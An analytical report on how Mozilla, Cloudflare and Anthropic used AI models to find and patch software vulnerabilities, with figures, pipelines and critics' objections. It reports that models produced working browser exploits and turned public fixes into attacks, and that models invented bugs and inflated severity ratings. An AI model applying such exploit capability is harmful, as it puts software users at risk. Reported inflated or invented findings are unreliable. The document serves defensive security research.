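A single flaw is also rarely enough to take over a computer through Firefox. An attacker who exploits an error in the code that displays web pages controls only a sandboxed process. Escaping the sandbox usually takes a second vulnerability, and the operating system has its own defences. Outside researchers had escaped several times in earlier years using similar methods, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block that whole type of attack. In the logs from the scan, Mozilla saw that agents had tried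 it many times and failed.

To test how close Opus 4.6 was to carrying out a real attack, Anthropic asked it to exploit the bugs it had found. It succeeded with two bugs in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it, but expected this gap to close as models improved.

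### The model or the system

The model, the scaffold and the scale of the search all changed between the 22 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6 and the 271 found with Mythos Preview, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. Outsiders found the 22 in a two-week search that began with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla found the 271 with its own pipeline, which had file rankings, a checking agent and engineers who knew the code. Mozilla doesn't report how many jobs or how much computing each model received.

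The April figures don't settle the matter either, although they include both Mythos Preview and other models in the same pipeline. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and the other models for 37, but Mozilla may have given Mythos Preview most of the jobs. On the other hand, earlier models had already found some of the easier bugs, which left harder ones for Mythos Preview. Only a paired comparison on the same version of Firefox could separate the two effects.

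Grinstead, who has worked with every stage of the pipeline, splits the credit between model and scaffold "close to 50-50", according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*. This is an impression, and even precise data might not give a better answer, because the gain from improving one can depend on the other. Suppose an old model in an old scaffold finds 10 bugs, upgrading either one alone raises that to 30, and upgrading both raises it to 100. Whichever upgrade comes first adds 20 bugs, and the second adds 70. Splitting the credit equally is then fair, but a team that made only one upgrade would get much less than half the gain. Mozilla's description suggests that something like this happened, since a better model improved the theories, the test pages and the explanations all at once.

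Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the model is special. When Mozilla announced its results, he called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Two months later, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true". The two statements are compatible, because another model might have found as many with the same pipeline and effort. But his second post offers no comparison between models to support its claim. He objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its results, which outsiders would need to check either his denial or Anthropic's claim.

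In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested small, cheap models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview in April 2026. He gave the models the relevant functions and asked for a security assessment. All eight recognised the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler and much harder to recognise. One model explained it completely, another explained it in part, and a third rated the code safe.

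Fort concludes that a company's advantage in this field comes from "the system, not the model". He thinks many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. He also cites the more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities that AISLE has found in over 30 projects, using models from several companies. These findings support his conclusion better than the experiment does, because AISLE's system had to find the flaws in whole projects.

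Critics usually reply that Fort had already done the hard part by choosing the function. Commenters in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort concedes that he gave his models the right code, sometimes with hints, and that their results are an upper limit on what they would achieve in a full search, but he argues that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way.

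A follow-up test strengthens the objection. At a reader's suggestion, Fort had six models assess the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, and a model flags all ten plus two thirds of the rest. Only one in 667 of its roughly 6,670 flags would be correct, which would give little help in finding the real vulnerabilities. The share of correct flags is probably higher in practice, since ordinary code looks less suspicious than a function that has just had a bug repaired.

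A reproducer could make the cheap models useful, because false alarms would never reach an engineer. If an agent could investigate each flag for $0.50, as Theori's agents did in AIxCC, checking all 6,670 would cost about $3,300. But Fort gave his models no tools and did not check whether a small model can also write the test that triggers the flaw. In Firefox, writing that test can be the hardest step. The 15-year-old bug appeared only when several distant parts of the browser interacted in an unusual way, which a model that saw a single function could hardly have worked out.

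Mozilla's experience supports Fort's view that the system is valuable. Opus 4.6, running in Mozilla's scaffold, found many previously unknown vulnerabilities, while earlier models that only read code had produced mostly noise. Mozilla hasn't published a comparison between small models and Mythos Preview, so its experience doesn't support the idea that small models would have done as well.

### Results since May

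The pace has dropped since April but remains far above that of 2025. In late October, Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley wrote that the Firefox team had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period a year earlier. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarises his post. Mozilla's chart shows 198 fixes from February to October 2025, so seven times as many would be about 1,390. Of these, 560 came in the months up to April 2026. If Holley counted in the same way as the chart, that leaves at least 830 for the following six months, or nearly 140 a month.

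Published advisories give a distorted picture of the trend. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its staff find, instead of grouping them. The number of CVEs would therefore have risen even if the number of bugs had stayed the same.

Firefox still contains flaws that a new model can find. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and that the company had sent Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). By then Mozilla had been scanning Firefox for nine months with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the 81 may be old flaws that those scans missed, and others may have been introduced by new code.

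In May, Mozilla planned to scan code changes as engineers submitted them, as well as searching existing files. Antipov reports that developers now check new changes for flaws. If this works, it should eventually matter more than the April clean-up, because it would catch flaws before they reach users. Mozilla hasn't published how many flaws these checks catch.

Publishing so many fixes has also created a risk, because Firefox is open source and anyone can see a fix in the code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, could turn such fixes into attacks. It compromised six recent Firefox releases with about $1,000 of computing. That result seems to support Mozilla's policy of treating every dangerous memory error as exploitable.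 It is also relevant to the argument over AISLE's test, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, and a model that might never have found the flaw can then exploit it.

Getting fixes to users, the last step of the workflow, has therefore become urgent. Mozilla has halved its release cycle, moved to weekly updates and again withholds the tests that accompany a fix until the update is out. It also plans to stagger fixes to the page-display code and the sandbox so that they aren't public at the same time. An attacker who learned of one flaw from its fix would still have to find the other independently. Mozilla has not set a date for staggering fixes. Browsers will still need a few days of testing before each release.

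## Cloudflare: filtering 20,799 candidate findings

Mozilla searched one program, mostly for memory errors that crash it. In spring 2026, Cloudflare, whose network sits between millions of web applications and their visitors, used Claude Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories for a wider range of problems. A crash couldn't confirm every kind of flaw, so Cloudflare built a long series of filters around the models. By June, the filters had reduced 20,799 candidate findings to 7,245 for its engineers to act on.

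### Why a general coding agent fell short

Cloudflare started in 2025 by asking a general coding agent to find the vulnerabilities in a repository. Few of the agent's findings were valuable, and it left most of the code unexamined. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these results to using a tool that didn't fit the task. Developers tune coding agents for one stream of work, such as adding a feature, so the agent reads a lot of code, forms one theory and pursues it. But finding vulnerabilities requires asking thousands of small, separate questions, each about one kind of mistake in one place.

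The context window made this worse, because the scaffold could discard an important early finding when it condensed a long history. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it, or about 100 lines, even with subagents. This is a rough guess, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, a session would still miss 99% of the code. Cloudflare found the same kind of agent useful when a researcher already had a lead and wanted a second opinion.

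### Eight stages of search

The system that replaced the single agent has eight stages.

| Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Recon | Survey the repository, describe how its parts fit together and draw up the first search tasks |
| Hunt | Search for one kind of flaw in one area per task, typically with about fifty agents at once |
| Validate | Try to disprove each finding |
| Gapfill | Return to areas that agents touched but didn't search thoroughly |
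| Dedupe | Merge findings that have the same underlying cause |
| Trace | Work out whether input from outside can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | Create new search tasks in the projects that a reachable flaw exposes |
| Report | Write up each finding in a fixed format that other software can search |

Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shared library for resizing images crashes when an image has a width of zero. Two of the company's services use the library only on images the company made, and a third uses it on uploads from the public. Only the third service has a vulnerability that an outsider can reach. The trace stage checks each service separately, and the feedback stage then sends agents to look more closely at the exposed one.

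Gapfill corrects the models' tendency to drift towards the kinds of flaw they have already found. Without it, a hunter that found two permission errors might spend the rest of its time looking for more.

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) describes a second system, which receives findings from the eight-stage search and from another automated source. It merges duplicates again, then has a different model judge afresh whether each finding belongs to the right repository, whether it poses a real risk, and whether a realistic attacker could trigger it over the internet. The answers set the priority for repair. Companies often set repair deadlines from a standard severity score alone, such as 30 days for anything rated high, so a flaw in unreachable code gets the same deadline as one that faces the public. Finally, an agent called the Fixer writes a patch, and a person decides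 whether to merge it into the code.

### Narrow tasks and a shared record

Cloudflare bases its case for narrow tasks on its engineers' experience. When they asked a model to find vulnerabilities anywhere in a repository, its search was unfocused. When they asked about one kind of flaw in one place and described the surrounding system, it worked much more like a human researcher. The model also reasoned better when they asked separately whether code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach it.

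*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Cloudflare hasn't published. The study gave four models either a minimal instruction or a detailed one with a map of how the program's functions call each other, then compared the severity-weighted number of confirmed flaws. The detailed instruction and map raised that number by 86% for a small model, 36% for a mid-tier one and 20% for a strong low-cost one. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the gain was 2%, which is within the variation between runs. So Cloudflare's survey stage might add little to what a model like Mythos Preview finds in each file. Cloudflare would still have to divide up the repository, though, because even a very capable model can't read all of it at once.

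The system keeps the state of a scan in a database instead of in any model's context window. A full scan of a complex repository takes hours, and the longest took just over 14. The database lets each agent start with only the facts its task requires, and if one agent's history is lost, the others' findings remain.

Cloudflare also ran other frontier models through the same search system. They found "a fair number" of the same flaws but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them. Cloudflare gives no counts, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the results, as it was at Mozilla.

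### A checker that may only object

Models that look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare saw far more findings hedged with words like "possibly" than solid ones, and more false alarms in projects written in languages like C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves. It added a second agent to check the first agent's findings before they enter the queue. The second agent uses a different model and different instructions, and its only job is to disprove those findings. It can't add its own. Cloudflare reports that setting two agents against each other works far better than telling one agent to be careful, though it gives no figures for the comparison.

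Agarwal (2026) worked alone on a similar method for 31 days and published more than Cloudflare did about how it failed. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a search of security libraries and other software in which agents told to refute each candidate finding rejected about 135 of 171 (79%). Some of the remaining findings were officially catalogued as vulnerabilities, and maintainers merged several fixes.

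In the worst failure, ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They shared the same wrong assumption about how the library behaves. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which refuted the finding. Agarwal now requires a test before any report goes out.

Tests can give false results too. A test for a leak in another library, wolfSSL, reported a leak that didn't exist because it detected a value the test itself had computed.

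Using a different company's model as the checker helped somewhat. It found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents using the first company's models had approved, and it rejected about five candidates that had survived all earlier review. But models from different companies are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. As models improve, a second one may become a weaker check on the mistakes that remain.

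A checker told to refute findings can also reject real flaws. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed one in an image-colour library because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. Agarwal overruled them, another agent found that a tiny file was enough, and the flaw later received a catalogue number. Nobody would have noticed the mistake without reviewing the rejected findings. Agarwal didn't test the method with parts removed, and Cloudflare hasn't published such a test, so the evidence for separate checkers consists of convincing cases, not a measured effect.

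### Failures that looked like clean results

Some of Cloudflare's agents crashed early, and the system recorded their areas as clean because an empty report looks the same whether the code is sound or the agent never examined it. The warning sign was a hunt that ended unusually fast without creating follow-up tasks. The system now marks every hunt with no findings as "shallow" and runs it again.

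If models tend to report bugs whether or not any exist, rerunning an agent because it found nothing gives it another chance to invent one. The rule makes sense only if a strong checker reviews the findings, and it makes the number of raw candidates a poor measure of anything.

The agents also had access to Semgrep, a conventional program that scans code for known risky patterns, but never used it. A diagram of the system would have shown Semgrep as part of the search, even though the results came from the models alone. With any scaffold, it is easy to assume wrongly that a tool was used, because models don't always call the tools they are given. The only way to check is to read the logs of tool calls.

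### From 20,799 to 7,245

Jones published the count for the system's whole life up to 18 June 2026.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the search | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| Added from another automated source | 1,784 |
| Pool in the second system | 13,841 |
| Duplicates | −5,442 |
| Wrong repository or low risk | −1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

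About 58% of the candidates passed the first system. The other 8,742 included duplicates, findings a person would have to reproduce before trusting them, and bugs Cloudflare handles elsewhere, so they weren't all false alarms.

The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% over time, which Jones credits to better information from the survey stage. The rate would also have fallen if the validator had become more lenient, so the drop alone doesn't show that hunting improved.

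The second system removed more findings as duplicates than for any other reason. Duplicates made up 39% of the pool, even though the first system had already merged some. Repeated scans find the same unrepaired flaw, and the other source may report it too. Some of the 1,154 findings in the next row went back into the system for another look, for example because they belonged to a different repository.

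Jones gives the overall reduction as roughly 65%, which matches the fall from 20,799 to 7,245. But the 7,245 includes findings from the other source. If all 1,784 of those reached the engineers, only 5,461 came from the search, a reduction of 74%. The true reduction is between roughly 65% and 74%.

These percentages don't measure the models' accuracy. Cloudflare tunes its hunters to over-report, since several minor flaws can combine into a serious one. A stricter setting would have produced fewer candidates and a higher survival rate from the same code.

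The filters saved a lot of work. If each item took a person an hour, 20,799 candidates would take about eleven and a half working years, and 7,245 findings would take about four.

It's harder to tell how many of the 7,245 are vulnerabilities, because the total includes configuration errors, risky dependencies and other bugs that Cloudflare doesn't consider exploitable from the internet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an earlier, narrower count on 22 May of 2,000 bugs in Cloudflare's most critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the company didn't release a figure.

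Jones also doesn't say how many findings engineers have fixed. He says the findings came from an isolated experiment and aren't unpatched vulnerabilities in the live environment, but also that security teams are still working through the reports and applying fixes. An outsider therefore can't tell how many of the 7,245 ever put a running service at risk.

### Patches and the people who merge them

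When Cloudflare first let a model write its own patches, a few that went out fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. The current system requires a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. In the image example, the test would resize an image of zero width. The old library has to crash, which shows that the bug is real, and the patched version has to handle the image without crashing.

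This rule catches patches that do nothing and many invented bugs, but a patch that rejected every image narrower than 100 pixels would also pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. At that rate, about six in a batch of 80 security patches would fail tests that the project already had.

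An automated comparison with the official repairs flagged 260 of the 877 patches for behaving differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. A difference in behaviour may be harmless, and to judge whether it is, a reviewer has to know what the program's users rely on.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that expert reviewers can usually tell whether a patch removes the cause of a flaw or only prevents the crash at the spot where it occurred, but that they work too slowly to keep up with the growing backlog. Cloudflare still uses human reviewers at this step, and the time they need now dominates the schedule.

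Jones illustrates the schedule with a typical repository of about 30,000 lines. The search takes three to four hours and yields 100 findings. The second system reduces them to 80 distinct bugs within another three hours. The Fixer spends an average of five minutes on each bug, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. The repository therefore has 80 proposed patches about 14 hours after the search began.

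About 10 of the 80 are urgent, so they go to human reviewers first and reach production in five days. The remaining 70 follow over 15 to 20 days, because releasing 80 changes at once would risk breaking the service. Finding the bugs and writing the patches takes about 3% of a 20-day schedule. A model that worked twice as fast would save seven hours, and the last patch would still arrive in the third week.

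These are round numbers from what Jones calls a realistic benchmark, so they may not match the average repository. The 20% reduction, from 100 to 80, is much smaller than the 65% reduction across the system's lifetime. Jones explains that the example covers a single pass, whereas repeated scans of the same code produce many more duplicates.

### Why nobody can count the missed flaws

Cloudflare's code, unlike the programs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, has no list of planted bugs to check a search against. Jones therefore tracks coverage instead of what he calls a "speculative recall score" (recall is the share of existing flaws that a search finds). The system divides each repository into cells, one for every combination of an area and a type of attack, and keeps sending agents to fill gaps until they stop finding anything. When engineers change an agent's instructions, they check on a separate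 repository whether the number of covered cells rises. Coverage shows where agents have looked, but an agent can search the right cell and still overlook the flaw.

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can estimate the number of flaws in code the same way. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, a second finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so 20 remain undiscovered.

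The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all the flaws are about equally easy to find. Suppose the code also contains 40 flaws that neither search can recognise. The overlap doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 100, but the true total is 140 and 60 flaws remain instead of 20. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), a study of when such estimates are valid, cites an attempt to apply the method to security audits by language models.

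Models tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests eight agents on known vulnerabilities, and the best four each find about 75%. If their misses were independent, three of these agents together would miss only 0.25^3, or 1.6%. The top three actually miss about 10%, and all eight together miss 23 vulnerabilities. An estimate of missed flaws based on how much the agents' findings overlap would therefore be too optimistic.

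Galea Curmi and Wilde showed that any one search misses many flaws. They ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public, and together these found 265 confirmed flaws. The most productive combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, so it missed at least 105. Adding a different model is worthwhile, because 14.3% of the flaws were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde don't claim to know how many flaws all 24 combinations missed.

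A company can also test its system by running it on code from before known vulnerabilities were fixed. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports such a test for a system with more than 100 specialised agents, built by a team that includes former members of Team Atlanta. The system found 96% of 28 past cases in one Windows component and all 7 in another. It also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished program, with no false alarms.

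These are impressive results on small samples. A system that finds only 65% of such flaws would still find seven out of seven about one time in twenty. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) also has only 40 code changes known to have introduced a vulnerability, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. Past cases are also flaws that somebody managed to find, and those still hidden may be harder to find. Microsoft cautions that its figures don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. Even so, we would learn more about Cloudflare's system from a test on past cases than from the number of candidates it filtered out.

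### Why Cloudflare thinks faster patching isn't enough

Several security teams told Cloudflare that they now aim to have a patch in production within two hours of a vulnerability's publication. Cloudflare considers this the wrong goal. If regression tests, which check that existing features still work, take a day, a team can meet the deadline only by skipping them. Cloudflare warns that the bugs this lets through tend to be worse than the one the team was trying to fix, and its own experience with model-written patches makes the warning credible.

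Cloudflare would rather make each flaw less useful to an attacker. Filters in front of an application can block an attack before it reaches the faulty code, and strict separation between systems limits how far an intruder can get. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) mentions an engineer who released a misconfigured internal tool. The mistake exposed only that tool because Cloudflare requires separate permission for each system. On an open internal network, it would have exposed everything nearby. The company can also send a new blocking rule to its whole network in under 30 seconds, compared with five days for an urgent patch.

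Cloudflare sells these defences, and it acknowledges that the architecture it recommends consists almost entirely of its own products. It also sells the search for vulnerabilities. *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Cloudflare began using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber in September 2026 to find and repair vulnerabilities for customers. The argument about regression tests holds regardless of Cloudflare's commercial interest. The claim that filters and separation stop attackers who use frontier models has less support, because Cloudflare hasn't published the results of its continuous tests. It also warns that such attackers can keep rewriting an attack until it gets past a filter.

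Anthropic puts more weight on speed. It advises developers to shorten their patch cycles and network operators to test and install patches sooner. But it also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

*Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* (Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues) describes a new customer service that combines the two approaches. The service proposes a patch and, where the evidence allows, a temporary blocking rule. Cloudflare's staff check the output, and the customer decides whether to install the patch. A rule that holds for a few days gives reviewers time to examine the patch properly. Mozilla is less able to do this because it can't put a filter between every Firefox user and the web.

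## Anthropic's open-source scanning: from candidate findings to patches

Mozilla and Cloudflare searched their own code and could have their own engineers fix it. Volunteers maintain many of the open-source libraries that other software depends on, and an outsider who finds a flaw in one can usually only report it and wait. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 suspected vulnerabilities to such projects. As far as it knows, the maintainers have patched 629 of them.

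### Project Glasswing and the separate scan

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their code before attackers had equally capable models. By 22 May, Anthropic reported, these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners don't have to publish what they fix, so outsiders can't count their repairs.

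Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and commentators often credit the results to Glasswing. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed it.

### Two routes to a maintainer

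A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and how serious, and write a report for the project's maintainer. The maintainer can then release a patch and publish an advisory, a notice that warns users about the flaw. Some maintainers release the patch without an advisory.

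Anthropic keeps the details private while the maintainer works on a fix, but it lists each finding in a public ledger as a hash, a code calculated from the finding's text. Changing one letter would change the hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text is still the same.

In the second route, Anthropic bypasses the outside firms and sends candidates straight to maintainers, who have to work out which ones are real. In May, Anthropic said it had sent all 1,129 of these unreviewed reports at the maintainers' request. By November the number had risen to 3,225, and Anthropic described the practice more broadly, saying that it reports some findings directly and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask for them. It is therefore unclear how many recipients had agreed to do the checking.

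### Where the findings pile up

The May figures come from the first version of Anthropic's public dashboard, published on May 22, and the November figures come from the November 2 update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
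| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports in May went to 281 projects, according to Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Those in November went to 680. The November totals appear to be the latest, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated them on 30 November.

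Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings by November, up from 6% in May. The patched findings make up 1.7% of all candidates, but that share is a poor measure of maintainers' response because they never saw most of the candidates, and some of those will turn out not to be real.

The largest backlog is of candidates waiting for the outside firms to review them. Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 190 candidates a week, while the models produced about 640. The number of unreviewed candidates grew from roughly 21,000 to 31,600. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review them all, even if Anthropic stopped scanning today. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get its backlog to maintainers.

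There is also a backlog of findings that the firms have confirmed but Anthropic hasn't reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through the reviewed route. That left a gap of 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Maintainers probably already knew about some of these, and Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the rest. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue for review but lengthen the queue for reporting, unless somebody also has time to prepare the reports and contact the projects.

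Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, or 71%. A reply doesn't mean the maintainer accepted the report, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports maintainers rejected. The 12% is therefore lower than the share of accepted vulnerabilities that maintainers have fixed, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### What "true positive" includes

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, a figure Anthropic calls its true positive rate. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary users can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic includes these because it gets its count from the firms and learns only later what the maintainer thinks.

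*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which security testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of Anthropic's newer scanning service. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid. The dashboard's definition would count the duplicates as true positives, for a rate of 99%. Excluding them lowers the rate to 88%, which is the share of findings that would have given a maintainer new and useful information.

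The 94.2% rate also applies to only 17% of the candidates. The firms didn't draw these at random, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate for the other 31,600 could be quite different. The 94.2% rate doesn't cover the 3,225 unreviewed reports either.

The confirmation rate rose from 91.4% on 26 August to 94.2% on 2 November, and the reason isn't clear. In August, 4,576 of the 5,008 candidates reviewed had been confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone can't add more confirmed findings than reviewed ones, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some rejected findings from the count. There may be good reasons for either, but the rise isn't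 evidence that the models became more accurate.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

Garrity has followed the programme since April and is its most persistent public critic. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and benefits from the attention, since his September review ends with an advertisement for the company. But he relies on Anthropic's own numbers. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen, who runs a smaller AI vulnerability search, checked Garrity's figures against the dashboard and found that they were right but some of his interpretations were wrong.

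In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger and the dashboard give different counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed. The difference had grown by his next review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Count | September review | November review |
|---|---|---|
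| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| "Patched upstream" on the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "withdrawn" in the ledger | 245 | 419 |
| Marked "duplicate" in the ledger | 2 | 1,654 |

This criticism is correct, because Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that arrived after the report but doesn't define "fixed", so readers can't reconcile the two counts. The higher count is probably more accurate, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although some may come from work outside the scan.

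The apparent rate of patching depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's November review reports only 15 new fixes in two months and calls the result damning, while the dashboard's patch count rose by 208, or about half, over the same period.

Garrity also objected in September that the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. It did, but the dashboard's 421 patches outnumbered the 245 withdrawals. A withdrawal also isn't always an error. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when it retracts a finding or learns that the issue was already known. It also does so when it edits the details, because the edited text gets a new hash and a new entry.

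The duplicates are a more serious problem, though not the one VulnCheck describes. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had already reported many of these to maintainers. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

Most of the duplicates were probably sent as unreviewed reports. In early October, Anthropic put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). A month later the dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which suggests that roughly a third of the unreviewed reports described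 a bug Anthropic had also reported elsewhere. Cloudflare's system removed a similar share of duplicates before its engineers saw them, but the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports apparently had to weed out the duplicates themselves.

The ledger has 5,276 entries that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn or marked as duplicates. For most of them, no outside firm had confirmed the finding before Anthropic reported it. Poireault's article wrongly describes these entries as validated, real and unique vulnerabilities, an error that favours Anthropic.

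Separately, Schneier thought in June that there was "something fishy" about so many findings and so few patches, and he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The ledger now allows audits like those by Garrity and Cornelißen, but outsiders can examine a finding only once Anthropic reveals it. When Garrity looked in June, ten findings were still hidden past the 90-day deadline.

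### How serious the flaws are

Claude gives every finding a severity rating before anyone else sees it. In September, Garrity looked at the ledger entries that also had a rating from the maintainer. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's own comparisons of Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms produced two quite different results.

| Who checked Claude's ratings | Findings compared | High or critical, according to Claude | High or critical, according to the checker |
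|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outside firms, May | 1,752 | 100% | 62% |
| Maintainers, September | Not given | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Outside firms, November | 1,868 | 77% | 76% |

The May comparison included only findings that Claude had rated high or critical. About 9% were not real, and the reviewers lowered another 28% to medium or low. Claude's ratings showed almost no inflation overall in November, when the firms lowered only 57 of its 1,430 high or critical findings to medium or low. Claude still overused the critical rating, since the firms agreed with 170 of its 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others to high.

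The choice of findings probably explains much of the difference between May and November, though Claude may also have become better at rating severity. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so one that Claude rated high and a firm reduced to low is probably not in the ledger yet, and the comparison wouldn't count it as a disagreement.

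Selection also affects Garrity's comparison, but in the other direction. If Anthropic picks findings partly because Claude rated them highly, it will pick many that Claude overrated, even if Claude underrates findings just as often. The maintainers' lower ratings therefore don't prove that Claude exaggerates in general. Maintainers also apply their own rules, and Anthropic notes that one may rate a flaw critical while another would rate it low.

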